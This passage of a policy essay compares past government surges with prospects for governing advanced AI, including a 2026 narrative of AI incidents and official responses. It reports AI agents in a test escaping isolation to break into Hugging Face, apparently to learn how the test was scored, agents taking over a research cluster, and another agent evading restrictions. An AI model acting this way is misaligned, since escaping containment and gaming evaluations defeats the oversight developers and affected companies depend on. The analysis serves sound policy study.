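|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable goal | Yes | Yes | No national target | Yes |
| Existing industry | Yes | Yes | Yes, but largely unused | Partly |
| Money without normal limits | Yes | Yes | No | Late |
| Delegated authority | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, to states |
| Tolerance of waste | Yes | Yes | No backup design | Little |

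A measurable goal is not enough, because the government missed its December vaccination target even though that target was as precise as the one for doses. Such a goal may still help, since everyone could see at once that the government had fallen short.

A state can build capacity quickly if it has an industry with related skills, even one that has never made the product needed. The United States produced fewer than 10,000 tons of synthetic rubber in 1941 and more than 700,000 in 1944, building on large oil and chemical companies whose engineers understood the processes involved. No company had brought a messenger RNA vaccine to market before 2020, but drug companies knew how to run trials and fill vials. Regulators can still hold an industry back, as they did in February 2020, when commercial and university laboratories could have made Covid-19 tests but weren't allowed to.

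Both successes received unusually large amounts of money at the start and neither failure did, so money is the best predictor in the table. But the money was useful only if officials could spend it. Warp Speed relied on the Army's contracting staff and on an existing law that let them negotiate agreements outside the usual purchasing rules. GAO reports that the program still had too few of these staff at first and was not authorized to add about 75 people until around May 2021.

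Delegation had mixed results. The CDC kept too much control over testing, but states had authority over vaccination and still struggled because they lacked funds. In the war, delegating the power to issue ratings caused the confusion over priorities. Roosevelt didn't create the Office of War Mobilization, which could settle disputes between agencies, until May 1943. Its director, James Byrnes, began with a staff of ten. He resolved many disputes, but output was already near its peak, so his office, like the Controlled Materials Plan, can't explain most of the surge.

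Tolerating waste is different from tolerating error, though the two are easy to confuse. Warp Speed paid for six vaccines, three of which still had no American authorization in January 2022, but it kept the trials that would reveal a bad one. The CDC, by contrast, relied on a single test and relaxed its usual precautions.

These comparisons can't show which conditions are necessary, because there are more conditions than cases, and hindsight may have influenced the choice of both. The First World War is a useful check. The United States entered it in April 1917 with a large industrial economy, plenty of money and ambitious production targets. Yet its forces fought largely with French and British munitions, and the war ended 19 months later. Gropman describes officials as inept, but the lack of time may have mattered just as much. In the Second World War, the steepest growth in output had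 not yet begun by December 1941, 19 months after Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes.

### What a surge costs

Rushing production can ruin some of the output. In early 2021, workers contaminated about 15 million doses of Janssen's vaccine with ingredients from AstraZeneca's at a Baltimore factory that Operation Warp Speed had helped to fund. Speeding up one product can also delay another. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can require suppliers to fill its priority orders first, as it did for COVID-19 vaccines. Warp Speed's managers called the law "not a miracle solution" and noted that the priority orders left less factory capacity for other lifesaving medicines.

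One historian whom Gropman cites estimates that American corporate profits after taxes more than doubled during the Second World War, adjusted for inflation, while workers gained 21 percent. Part of the increase was a recovery from the Depression. Many contracts guaranteed companies their costs plus a profit, which encouraged them to accept risky work but gave them little reason to economize. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, thought that a capitalist country could not prepare for war unless business made money from it. He was probably right that firms needed a profit, but they may not have needed one this large. Factories kept producing even though Congress taxed excess profits heavily and let officials renegotiate contracts.

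Emergency powers can do more lasting harm. Early in 1942 Roosevelt authorized the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast, and the government imprisoned about 120,000 people without charge. The last camp closed in 1946, but the order formally remained in effect until 1976. Truman's 1950 emergency declaration for the Korean War stayed in force until 1978, and later presidents used it for purposes unrelated to Korea.

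Some emergency powers end soon after the emergency. The government ended gasoline rationing within a day of Japan's surrender announcement and abolished the War Production Board that fall. Drivers and manufacturers had strong reasons to demand an end to these controls, and Congress had begun planning in 1944 for the end of the war. The prisoners in the camps had very little political influence. This contrast suggests that an emergency power is most likely to persist when the people it burdens are few or weak, which is a reason to set an expiration date in advance.

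A power that outlasts one emergency can also be useful in a later one. Officials revived the Controlled Materials Plan during the Korean War, as Time reported, and the Defense Production Act of 1950 was still available in 2020. But sometimes a government loses too much capacity after an emergency. When Warp Speed's successor dissolved at the end of 2021, the health department took over its work without a plan to fill the staff shortages the department had identified, according to GAO.

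### Estimating the lead time

American testing took about seven weeks to become widely available to public laboratories, and the vaccines took 11 months to reach the public. Although testing came sooner, it was the greater failure, because it was useful mainly before the virus had spread.

How long a surge takes depends on its slowest essential step. Suppose a response needs staff who take 12 months to train, a factory that takes nine months to build, and contracts that take two months to sign, and all three can proceed at once. If the crisis comes with six months' warning, the government must have completed six months of the training and three months of the building before the warning. Signing the contracts faster wouldn't help. Both sides of the original disagreement can therefore be right about the same crisis, because governments can often find money and grant authority within weeks but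 can't produce decades of research or experienced engineers that quickly.

Nobody knows in advance how long each step will take in a new kind of crisis, but drills that require real output could provide estimates. For example, a government could give laboratories the genome of an unfamiliar, harmless virus without notice and measure how long they take to deliver 10,000 working tests. Researchers could also compare past attempts to build capacity quickly, including little-remembered failures, and record how much relevant science and industry existed at the start. If vaccines for well-studied families of viruses consistently arrived sooner than others with similar funding, the difference would show how much time earlier research saves.

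Better records from successful programs would help too. GAO examined Warp Speed's schedule from May 2021 and could not find a valid critical path, the longest chain of steps that depend on one another. A delay anywhere on that path delays the whole project. Planners who want to repeat the program's success therefore can't tell from that schedule which steps they would need to start earlier.

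## Do past crises show how governments will handle advanced AI?

A surge begins only when a government decides it faces an emergency, and people who fear advanced AI often doubt that governments will decide in time. They worry about systems that nobody can control, or that a small group could use to cause enormous harm. Much of their evidence comes from the pandemic, which followed years of expert warnings.

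### Experience, warning signs and consensus

In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, Victoria Krakovna (2020) asks whether a gradual arrival of advanced AI would be safer than a sudden one. She uses Paul Christiano's definition of a "slow takeoff", in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a slow takeoff would be very fast, since doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with roughly 3 percent recently.

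In principle, a slow takeoff lets institutions learn from weaker AI systems, act on warning signs and agree in time that the problem is serious. Krakovna argues that the Covid-19 pandemic offered the same opportunities and that most institutions missed all of them. Governments had fought SARS, but the lessons did not carry over well to a virus that people without symptoms could spread. Western countries had at least a month to buy protective equipment and build up testing while the virus spread in China, and most did not. As late as March 2020, many people still compared it to flu, so a government that acted in time risked looking hysterical. Krakovna expects the same with AI, because people can keep dismissing each new system as not real AI. Unless institutions improve first, she sees no clear reason to think a slow takeoff would be much safer than a fast one.

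South Korea is an exception, since it reformed its laws after MERS and was ready for COVID-19. But the two diseases come from related viruses, whereas an advanced AI system may fail in ways that weaker ones never did. A follow-up to Krakovna's post is slightly more hopeful. Britain delayed a lockdown against the Alpha variant to avoid canceling Christmas. But governments generally reacted faster to the later Omicron variant than to the original virus, so practice seems to help, at least against similar dangers.

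### Soares's argument from virus research

Nate Soares, who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, made a more specific argument in 2022. It concerns gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter a pathogen in ways that may make it more dangerous, for example to learn whether a bird flu could spread between people. The argument has four premises:

1. COVID-19 gave governments an unusually strong reason to stop research that might start a pandemic.
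2. Stopping this research is much easier than restraining AI, because only a few scientists want it, while a huge industry wants AI.
3. Governments did not stop it, although people worked hard to persuade them.
4. Governments that fail at an easy task after a disaster will also fail at a harder one.

Soares concludes that a warning shot from AI would not lead governments to restrain it. He had told people who worry about catastrophes to treat pandemic policy as a practice run, and he thought they had achieved almost nothing. American spending decisions support his conclusion. President Biden's Build Back Better plan originally included $30 billion for pandemic preparedness, but negotiators dropped the money.

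The pandemic was a less direct warning about laboratories than its death toll suggests, because nobody has established whether the virus escaped from a laboratory or came from an animal. A politician who believed it came from a market had much less reason to restrict research.

Even if governments failed this test, it was only one test. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that governments respond well to warnings. She puts the chance of a ban on dangerous virus research after a pandemic at 60 percent if they do and 10 percent if they don't. Seeing no ban should lower her confidence that governments respond well to 31 percent (0.2 ÷ 0.65), which is a large drop but far from proof that they respond badly. Counting each country's inaction as a separate failure would add little evidence, because governments watched one another and heard similar scientific advice.

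Competence also varies by subject. The American government shipped a faulty COVID-19 test in February 2020, but by the summer it was funding vaccines that proved successful. Because a government can fail at an easy task and succeed at a harder one, how governments handled virus research is weaker evidence of how they will handle AI.

Critics of the argument also list dangers that governments did act on, including the Year 2000 problem. In 1991 Congress began funding the Nunn-Lugar program to secure and dismantle Soviet nuclear weapons. By the end of 1996 Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had sent the warheads they inherited to Russia. After fragments of a comet hit Jupiter in 1994, Congress asked NASA to find at least 90 percent of the nearby asteroids more than a kilometer wide, and NASA had done so by about 2011. But it fell far short of meeting a 2020 deadline for finding most of the smaller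 asteroids that could still destroy a city.

None of these efforts took a profitable product away from anyone. Software owners were protecting their own businesses, the post-Soviet states received money, and no industry depends on asteroids. The examples show that governments can act against an unfamiliar or improbable danger, but not that they will act against a rich industry. Soares's defenders reply that AI is harder than any of these problems, so matching past successes would not be enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded Soares's institute, illustrates this with imaginary nuclear weapons that produce gold. The higher the owner turns one up, the more gold it produces, until at some unknown setting it destroys the world.

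Another reply is that COVID-19 killed people without threatening states, and some governments gained power from it. A government that expected AI to overthrow it would have a motive to act that governments lacked during the pandemic. This fits the theory that rulers act when inaction endangers their own position. But a ruler who thinks AI could threaten his state may decide to build it before his rivals do. Stalin responded to the bombing of Hiroshima by speeding up his own atomic bomb program.

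### American policy on dangerous virus research

Soares's claim that governments had not stopped dangerous virus research needs updating. In 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the Obama administration had already paused funding for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS. Britschgi (2025), in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, describes what followed. Funding resumed under a 2017 framework that required a government panel to vet the riskiest experiments, but the panel reviewed only a handful and let almost all of them proceed unchanged. A 2024 policy would have clarified which experiments needed this review but left the decision to the agencies that funded them, such as the National Institutes of Health. The second Trump administration suspended that policy before it took effect.

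In May 2025 President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China, and a suspension of such work elsewhere until a permanent policy was ready. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, he also asked for a strategy for research that is not federally funded, which earlier policies had not covered.

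NIH stopped considering new grants of this kind within two days, and in July it suspended 40 existing projects. Critics complained that the list included bacteria and fungi that posed little danger to the public, but almost no viruses. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist who has long opposed gain-of-function research, told Britschgi that the officials in charge of virology had nullified the order by not reporting their own projects. If true, his accusation would explain why the list had so few viruses. The White House then missed its September 2 deadline for the permanent policy.

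*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated July 20, more than ten months after that deadline. It bans federal funding for experiments that seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, and that could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it resist vaccines or drugs, and recreating an extinct one. An agency can fund an experiment that only might lead to such an outcome once a review board has examined and recommended it. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

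In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson (2026), who has criticized such experiments for years, largely welcomes the policy. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the policy prohibits such broad categories of research that the country will be less able to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

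The ban has large gaps. According to a footnote, stopping all such research would require a new law, because the policy controls only federal money. Institutions that take no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight. The funding agencies set up the review board, which only advises them. Purely computational work remains legal unless it involves a foreign country or organization on a list of concern. The policy also does not ban the use of AI in hazardous biological projects, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

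Enforcement relies heavily on researchers' honesty. Scientists first judge whether their own proposals are dangerous, and the board may audit up to 25 percent of those they declare safe. A scientist who hides a dangerous project may have only a one in four chance of being audited that year, although the funding agency might also notice.

Implementation is slow as well. According to NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects the agency had already identified would stay paused until it wrote its own requirements. Agencies had 120 days, until November 17, to issue guidance to research institutions. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of policy changes for researchers, still included no NIH requirements. The list may have been out of date, and another passage of the policy gives department heads 180 days,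 until mid-January 2027. NIH did issue rules on November 13 requiring grant holders to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that follow a national screening policy. Grant holders have until July 2027 to comply. The original deadline for that screening policy was August 2025.

The restriction took six and a half years from the first known COVID-19 cases and covers only one country's public funding. It came from an administration whose health officials blamed a laboratory for the pandemic, not from the patient persuasion Soares had recommended. People who hope a disaster will bring their preferred reform may have to wait for a government that interprets the disaster as they do.

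The US government could stop funding virus experiments without asking Congress, but that method will be hard to copy for AI. Private investors and companies fund most of the work at frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their time, so a president can't stop it by withholding grants. Restraining these developers would probably require the kind of law that still doesn't exist for private virus research.

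### Best-shot, weakest-link or additive?

AI risk combines several kinds of problem. Learning to build advanced AI that reliably does what people intend may be a best-shot problem, because a single laboratory could find a method and publish it for everyone. Governments would then do well to fund several approaches, as Operation Warp Speed did. But the method might make AI systems slower or more expensive, and a developer in a hurry could leave it out.

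Restraining every developer that could build something dangerous is a weakest-link problem. If each of five developers has an independent 95 percent chance of behaving safely in a given year, the chance that all five do is 77 percent. It falls to 8 percent with 50 developers, or with five who must each behave safely for ten years in a row. The smallpox campaign could stop after the last case, but restraint would have to last as long as anyone could build a dangerous system. The weakest link would matter less if careful developers had much stronger systems and could use them to contain the others.

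Slowing a race between developers can be an additive problem or a threshold problem, depending on the measure. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* counts several quite different measures as "slowing down". One is moving people and money from very large models to other projects, and each departure slows the race a little. Another is halting a category of work until developers are confident that it is safe.

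If danger appears abruptly at an unknown level of capability, a race resembles the experiments with uncertain thresholds. Suppose five developers build on one another's advances, and one of the next 100 advances, all equally likely, will cause a disaster. Each advance earns its maker 10, but in a disaster every developer would lose 300. The next advance has a 1 percent risk of disaster, so the expected loss is 3 for its maker and 15 for the five together. As a group they should stop now, because 15 is more than the advance earns, but each developer still gains by continuing. A developer who considers only the next step will not stop until fewer than 30 of the 100 advances remain, when the risk exceeds 1 in 30 and the developer's own expected loss exceeds 10. The chance that the disaster happens before then is 70 percent.

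If everyone knew which advance was fatal, no developer would make it for a gain of 10. Research that locates dangerous capabilities could therefore help, though groups in laboratory experiments cooperated only when the range of uncertainty was very narrow. Governments could also agree on an artificial threshold, such as a limit on the computing power used to train a model. Such a limit would be easier to monitor, but the real danger might lie below it.

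### Comparing AI with earlier cases

Four features help to show which earlier cases AI resembles.

| | Private profit at stake | Whom governments must restrain | How outsiders can check | Visible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Modest once substitutes existed | A few dozen manufacturers | Air samples | A measured hole in the ozone layer |
| Fossil fuels | Very large | Producers and users everywhere | Fuel records and satellites | Gradual warming |
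| Nuclear weapons | Mostly military contracts | A limited number of states | Inspectors account for nuclear material | Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| Gain-of-function research | Small | Laboratories, many with public money | Mostly the researchers' own reports | A pandemic of disputed origin |
| Frontier AI | Very large | A few leading developers, then their followers | Data centers are visible, but their calculations are not | Incidents whose meaning people dispute |

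The money at stake makes AI more like fossil fuels than like CFCs or virus research, which supports Soares. The small number of leading companies is more encouraging, because governments can negotiate with five companies far more easily than with every driver and power station. But a trained model is a computer file that a thief can copy, whereas making plutonium requires a reactor and a plant to extract it.

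Visible harm may be the most serious difficulty, because people can disagree about what an AI incident shows. A comment on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern's objection that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". He was writing about a Microsoft chatbot that had been hostile to users in 2023. Some people saw evidence of a deeper danger, while others saw a minor bug that engineers could easily patch. The AI incidents of 2026 are open to the same dispute. By contrast, anyone could read the measurements of the ozone hole, though scientists still had to explain it.

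A frightening incident can also backfire by making dangerous AI more attractive to governments. If an AI system breaks into a well-defended network, some officials will want to restrain such systems, but others will want to acquire one.

### The case for optimism

Governments may have unusually good points of control over AI. Training a leading model takes large numbers of specialized chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. A few cooperating governments could therefore control the chip supply, somewhat as governments have controlled uranium and CFC production, without policing every laptop. They could limit who gets the chips or require buyers to report how they use them.

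That advantage could shrink. If better software halved the computing power needed for a given capability every year, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 3,000 in five years. Controls on chips would still slow the most advanced projects, whose developers always want more, but they would gradually stop holding back everyone else. So chip controls could provide extra time, and their value depends on what governments and researchers do with it.

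Leading developers have also asked for regulation. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, urged the US Senate to create an agency that would license the most capable models. Self-interest could explain such requests, because a company that fears losing customers while it tests a model carefully has good reason to want a rule that also slows its rivals. American carmakers wanted such a rule in 1942, and DuPont became more willing to accept limits on CFCs for similar reasons. But a company that welcomes regulation in general may still oppose a particular law. OpenAI opposed a California safety bill in 2024, arguing that such rules should be federal.

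### Could AI make governments more capable?

Krakovna raises the hope that rapid technological change will produce more competent institutions, though she thinks it could also produce chaos before better ones replace the old. AI could relieve some of the shortages that have hampered governments in past crises. In 2025, software that reads documents well could have searched NIH's grants for dangerous virus experiments without relying on the officials who managed those grants. It could also help a small regulator review safety tests, or do work that would otherwise wait a year for trained staff.

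Better information helps only if someone wants to act on it. According to Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who briefly advised NIH on the new policy, the internal arguments were largely about how much the public could see and whether officials could bypass the process for national security. A search tool could not settle those arguments. Similarly, a statistical system would not have saved villages during the Great Leap Forward if local leaders had kept entering false harvest figures.

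AI will also make regulation harder if developers adopt it faster than regulators do. If a ministry doubles its output while the companies it oversees triple theirs, it has more capacity than before but less control over them. It may even depend on those companies for its tools.

The larger worry is that governments might misuse the extra power. If state capacity amplifies rulers' decisions, AI could amplify harmful ones as easily as it could famine relief. A government that could collect revenue and enforce its orders mostly with machines would also need to bargain with its subjects less than the European rulers Tilly studied did. AI could then weaken the restraints that have kept most strong states from abusing their power.

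### What the disagreement turns on

What past crises imply for AI depends on how much governments need to do. Soares considers the possibility that AI will go well if governments just avoid a few bad mistakes, such as breaking up a careful company shortly before it solves the safety problem, but he finds this hard to believe. Someone who believes it can accept his account of the pandemic and still be optimistic. If safety requires a worldwide halt, optimism depends on expecting governments to perform better than they ever have.

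People also disagree about how much time there is. Soares has some sympathy for the view that advisers who were too junior to influence policy during COVID-19 will hold senior positions in 20 years. That will help only if the danger is 20 years away. A long delay would give institutions more practice but also give more developers the means to build dangerous systems.

The type of warning matters too. An AI disaster with a clear cause and an available remedy would resemble MERS in South Korea, where reform followed quickly. A disaster that experts could plausibly blame on careless users, bad software or a foreign government would resemble COVID-19, whose origin was disputed. Soares's argument would look much weaker if, after a limited incident, a government stopped a profitable AI project over its developer's objections and rival countries also held back. If governments agreed that an incident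 was serious but still let every large project continue, it would be hard to blame the failure on a lack of warning.

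## What governments have been able to do about advanced AI

In July 2026, AI systems caused the kind of limited but alarming incident that commentators had been arguing about. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, could attack computer systems. Between July 11 and 13, agents that were supposed to be isolated broke into Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and data for other developers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, apparently to find out how the test was scored.

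To manage a danger like this, a government has to detect it, understand it and have the legal authority to respond. It also has to act before the situation changes and, if the danger crosses borders, coordinate with other governments. Governments had done poorly at most of these tasks by December 2026, though for different reasons.

### Detecting danger

Hugging Face noticed the breach first and disclosed it on July 16. On July 20, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out, and it told the public the next day. Members of Congress reacted to OpenAI's announcement. FedScoop, a news site about government technology, quotes Republican congressman Jay Obernolte as saying it "underscores the urgency" of the work of the federal center that tests AI models.

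Several rules and proposals would require developers to report such incidents.

| | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers to a state emergency office | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers to the state | 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
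| Request from House Democrats | Five leading companies to Congress | 48 hours | A request without penalties |

According to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, the request counts the 48 hours from when a company detects an incident. The two state laws also count from when the developer learns of the problem. If the 48-hour rule had applied in July, OpenAI's report would have been due on July 22, a day after the company told the public. A deadline matters more when a company doesn't want to disclose an incident. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, complains that OpenAI still hasn't fully explained another incident, in which a group of agents took over one of its research clusters.

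The definition of an incident may matter more than the deadline for reporting one. Under California's law, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, unless it does so in a test designed to elicit that behavior. A developer could therefore argue that it did not have to report a break-in that hurt nobody.

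### Understanding what the models can do

Britain, the United States and the European Union each have a public body whose staff can test advanced AI models. These bodies differ greatly in resources and powers.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | About £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff (2025) | $10 million to $15 million a year | More than 125 staff (2025), many with other duties |
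| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Can demand it by law since August 2026 |
| Power to stop a model | None | None | Can order a company to restrict or withdraw one |

A government can learn a good deal about AI models without legal powers, as long as companies cooperate. The British institute, for example, has tested leading American models before their release since 2024. CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also depends on cooperation. According to NIST's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)*, its job is to help companies develop voluntary standards and to make voluntary agreements with them.

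CAISI is small, given that most of the leading AI developers are based in the United States. IFP, a think tank that wants to expand it, puts its operating budget at $15 million and says this is too little for the tasks the Trump administration has given it. (A less reliable source, Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, gives $10 million.) Britain spends more than five times even the higher figure. Obernolte thinks CAISI needs close to $100 million a year, and the White House's science director has told lawmakers that it would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. In the summer of 2026, Obernolte proposed $100 million in an amendment that the committee's leading Democrat was ready to support, but he withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know exactly what the center would need.

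The center's findings also help only the people who can see them. It has published assessments of Chinese models, including NIST's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. But in June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked two White House officials in a letter to have the center resume publishing its findings on frontier models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Officials may have good reasons to keep some results secret, since details of what a model can attack could help an attacker, but secrecy makes it harder for Congress to judge whether the government understands the danger.

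### Legal authority

American officials could investigate the July break-in as a computer crime. But the main federal law against hacking applies to people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and OpenAI's staff do not seem to have intended the break-in. Congress had passed no law that let an agency order a company to stop training or testing a dangerous model.

On August 2, 2026, three weeks after the attack, the European Commission gained the power to demand documents from a developer, test a model itself, and order the developer to reduce a serious risk or take the model off the European market. It exercises these powers through the AI Office, and can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are much stronger than any in the United States, but they were written mainly for models that companies sell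 in Europe. The agents involved in the July attack were in an internal test in the United States, so it is unclear how far the Commission could have intervened.

Some American states have passed their own laws, including California, New York and, in 2026, Illinois. These laws rely mostly on disclosure. Developers must publish their safety procedures, follow them and report certain incidents. California can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation, a small sum for a leading developer. The federal government could still override the states, but according to National Law Review, Congress is now much less likely to do so because most Democrats want federal rules to be a minimum that states may exceed.

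### Acting in time

Companies were the first to slow down. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its newest models for two weeks, and Anthropic, another leading developer, paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September another OpenAI agent got around its restrictions, and the company said it would pause training and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. These pauses were voluntary, so the companies can decide when to end them. The table shows how long the main responses took.

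| Response | Days after OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|
| EU enforcement powers begin | 12 (scheduled years earlier) | Yes |
| OpenAI announces its first pause | 28 | No |
| United States and China agree on a channel for reporting incidents | 66 | No |
| White House accord with six companies | 70 | No |
| Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force | 75 | It has no new powers |
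| The Force's report is due | About 195 | No |

In the accord of September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised to maintain internal controls and hire outside auditors. No court can enforce these promises. They may still have some effect, because a company that breaks a public commitment to the president risks losing government contracts and goodwill. The accord therefore depends on this president's priorities.

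Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, named after his preferred term for AI. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads it together with the head of the Federal Trade Commission and two other officials. ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) notes that Clayton has no background in technology, though he once ran the agency that regulates American stock markets. Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that the Force has 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI. Under its charter, the Force is also supposed to review how the government learns of breaches and recommend a stronger response "under existing authorities". That wording suggests the Force will look for better ways to use the government's existing powers, which is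 useful but won't give any agency the power to stop a dangerous test.

### Coordinating with China

The United States and China have the most important AI developers, and their governments reached an agreement faster than their history might suggest. At a summit in Washington in September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence" and the Chinese one uses "AI".

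In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) in The Straits Times. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

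The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent announced a further agreement on military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him describing it in two ways: that humans should always be involved in any military decision AI makes, and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The second is much weaker, because it would allow an autonomous drone to choose its own targets once a human had approved the operation. It is still broader than the November 2024 statement, in which Xi and President Biden agreed only that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

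None of these agreements restrains what either country builds, and the public accounts mention no inspections. The incident channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. It may stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but each government decides what to report and can report only what its companies have told it. The two countries are still competing. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips in data centers abroad, and China objected. Trump had said in September that he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI.

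### Congress before and after the elections

In mid-September, Congress was far from agreement and Trump still opposed regulation, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). But some members of both parties wanted legislation. The Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing Senate leaders for a vote on their AI bill, as Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). Another group, including the Republican majority leader John Thune, was working on a separate safety bill. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, cites reports that the group acted largely because an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned over fears that AI would get out of control. If so, the resignation may have influenced these senators more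 than a break-in by hundreds of AI agents did.

Democrats then won both chambers in November. They will hold at least 259 of 435 seats in the House and 56 of 100 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new Congress cannot act until it meets in January 2027. Even if every Democrat supports a safety bill, it will need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to override a veto by Trump.

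Wiblin, who wants much stricter rules, suggests several ways around a veto. Congress could attach AI provisions to bills that a president can hardly refuse to sign, such as the annual defense budget. It could also fund CAISI properly, hold up appointments, and require company staff to answer questions under oath. Lau and colleagues report that House leaders of both parties already support adding limits on chip exports to this year's defense bill. A new bipartisan group of more than two dozen House members also plans to investigate AI incidents as they happen, using its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies. This is a sensible improvisation, but a requirement to report incidents would be much better than relying on contacts.

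Voters have given politicians some reason to act on AI. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent said that AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the poll asked about the two together, so it doesn't show how much voters cared about each. Voters also passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centers, which use a lot of electricity and land. On November 9, six days after the election, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect households from the cost of powering data centers. If voters were mostly worried about their electricity bills, Congress could satisfy them without doing anything about dangerous models.

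### Testing governments against 28 imagined crises

July's breach tested only a few of the abilities a government might need. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) propose a way to identify the others before a crisis. Governments usually rank dangers by likelihood and harm and prepare for the highest-ranked, which is how Britain came to prepare for influenza. Mengesha and colleagues think this cannot work for AI because experts disagree too much about what is likely. They suggest imagining many different crises and asking which abilities would help in most of them.

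They consider four types of crisis: loss of control over an AI system, seizure of power with the help of AI, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each type they pick three yes-or-no questions, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and look for a scenario to fit each combination of answers. This allows eight scenarios per type, or 32 in total, though their collection has 28. They also list 65 abilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing a model that is already in use.

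For each pairing of an ability with a scenario, a rater first judges whether the ability would meet a need that the crisis creates, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. The rater then scores the ability from 1 to 3 on how much it would help and how much it would harm others. A cautious planner might use the completed table to pick abilities that often help and rarely backfire, while another might consider only the worst scenarios.

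The pilot covered 13 of the 65 abilities, and no more than two people rated each one. The raters were the researchers themselves. With that warning, they found that:

- governments could not improvise 12 of the 13 abilities in most of the scenarios that called for them;
- existing institutions could cope with part of the response to biological attacks and cyberattacks, but were much less able to deal with loss of control or seizures of power;
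- some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 abilities at once, while biological scenarios required few;
- mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most strategies.

A response that fails if any one of 12 abilities is missing is a weakest-link problem inside a single government. If the government has a 90 percent chance of having each ability ready, independently of the others, its chance of having all 12 is 28 percent.

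The difference between types of crisis is plausible, because governments have had police, public health laboratories and cybersecurity agencies for decades and have never had to recapture an AI system. But the method may exaggerate the difference. One of the three questions for loss-of-control scenarios is whether AI has begun to improve itself without much human help, so about half of those scenarios include a much faster and stranger opponent. The biological and cyber scenarios don't vary in this way. Raters also had to guess how well a government would do something that none has tried. And they rated a generic competent government, so the results are little help in judging whether, for example, Britain would do better than the United States.

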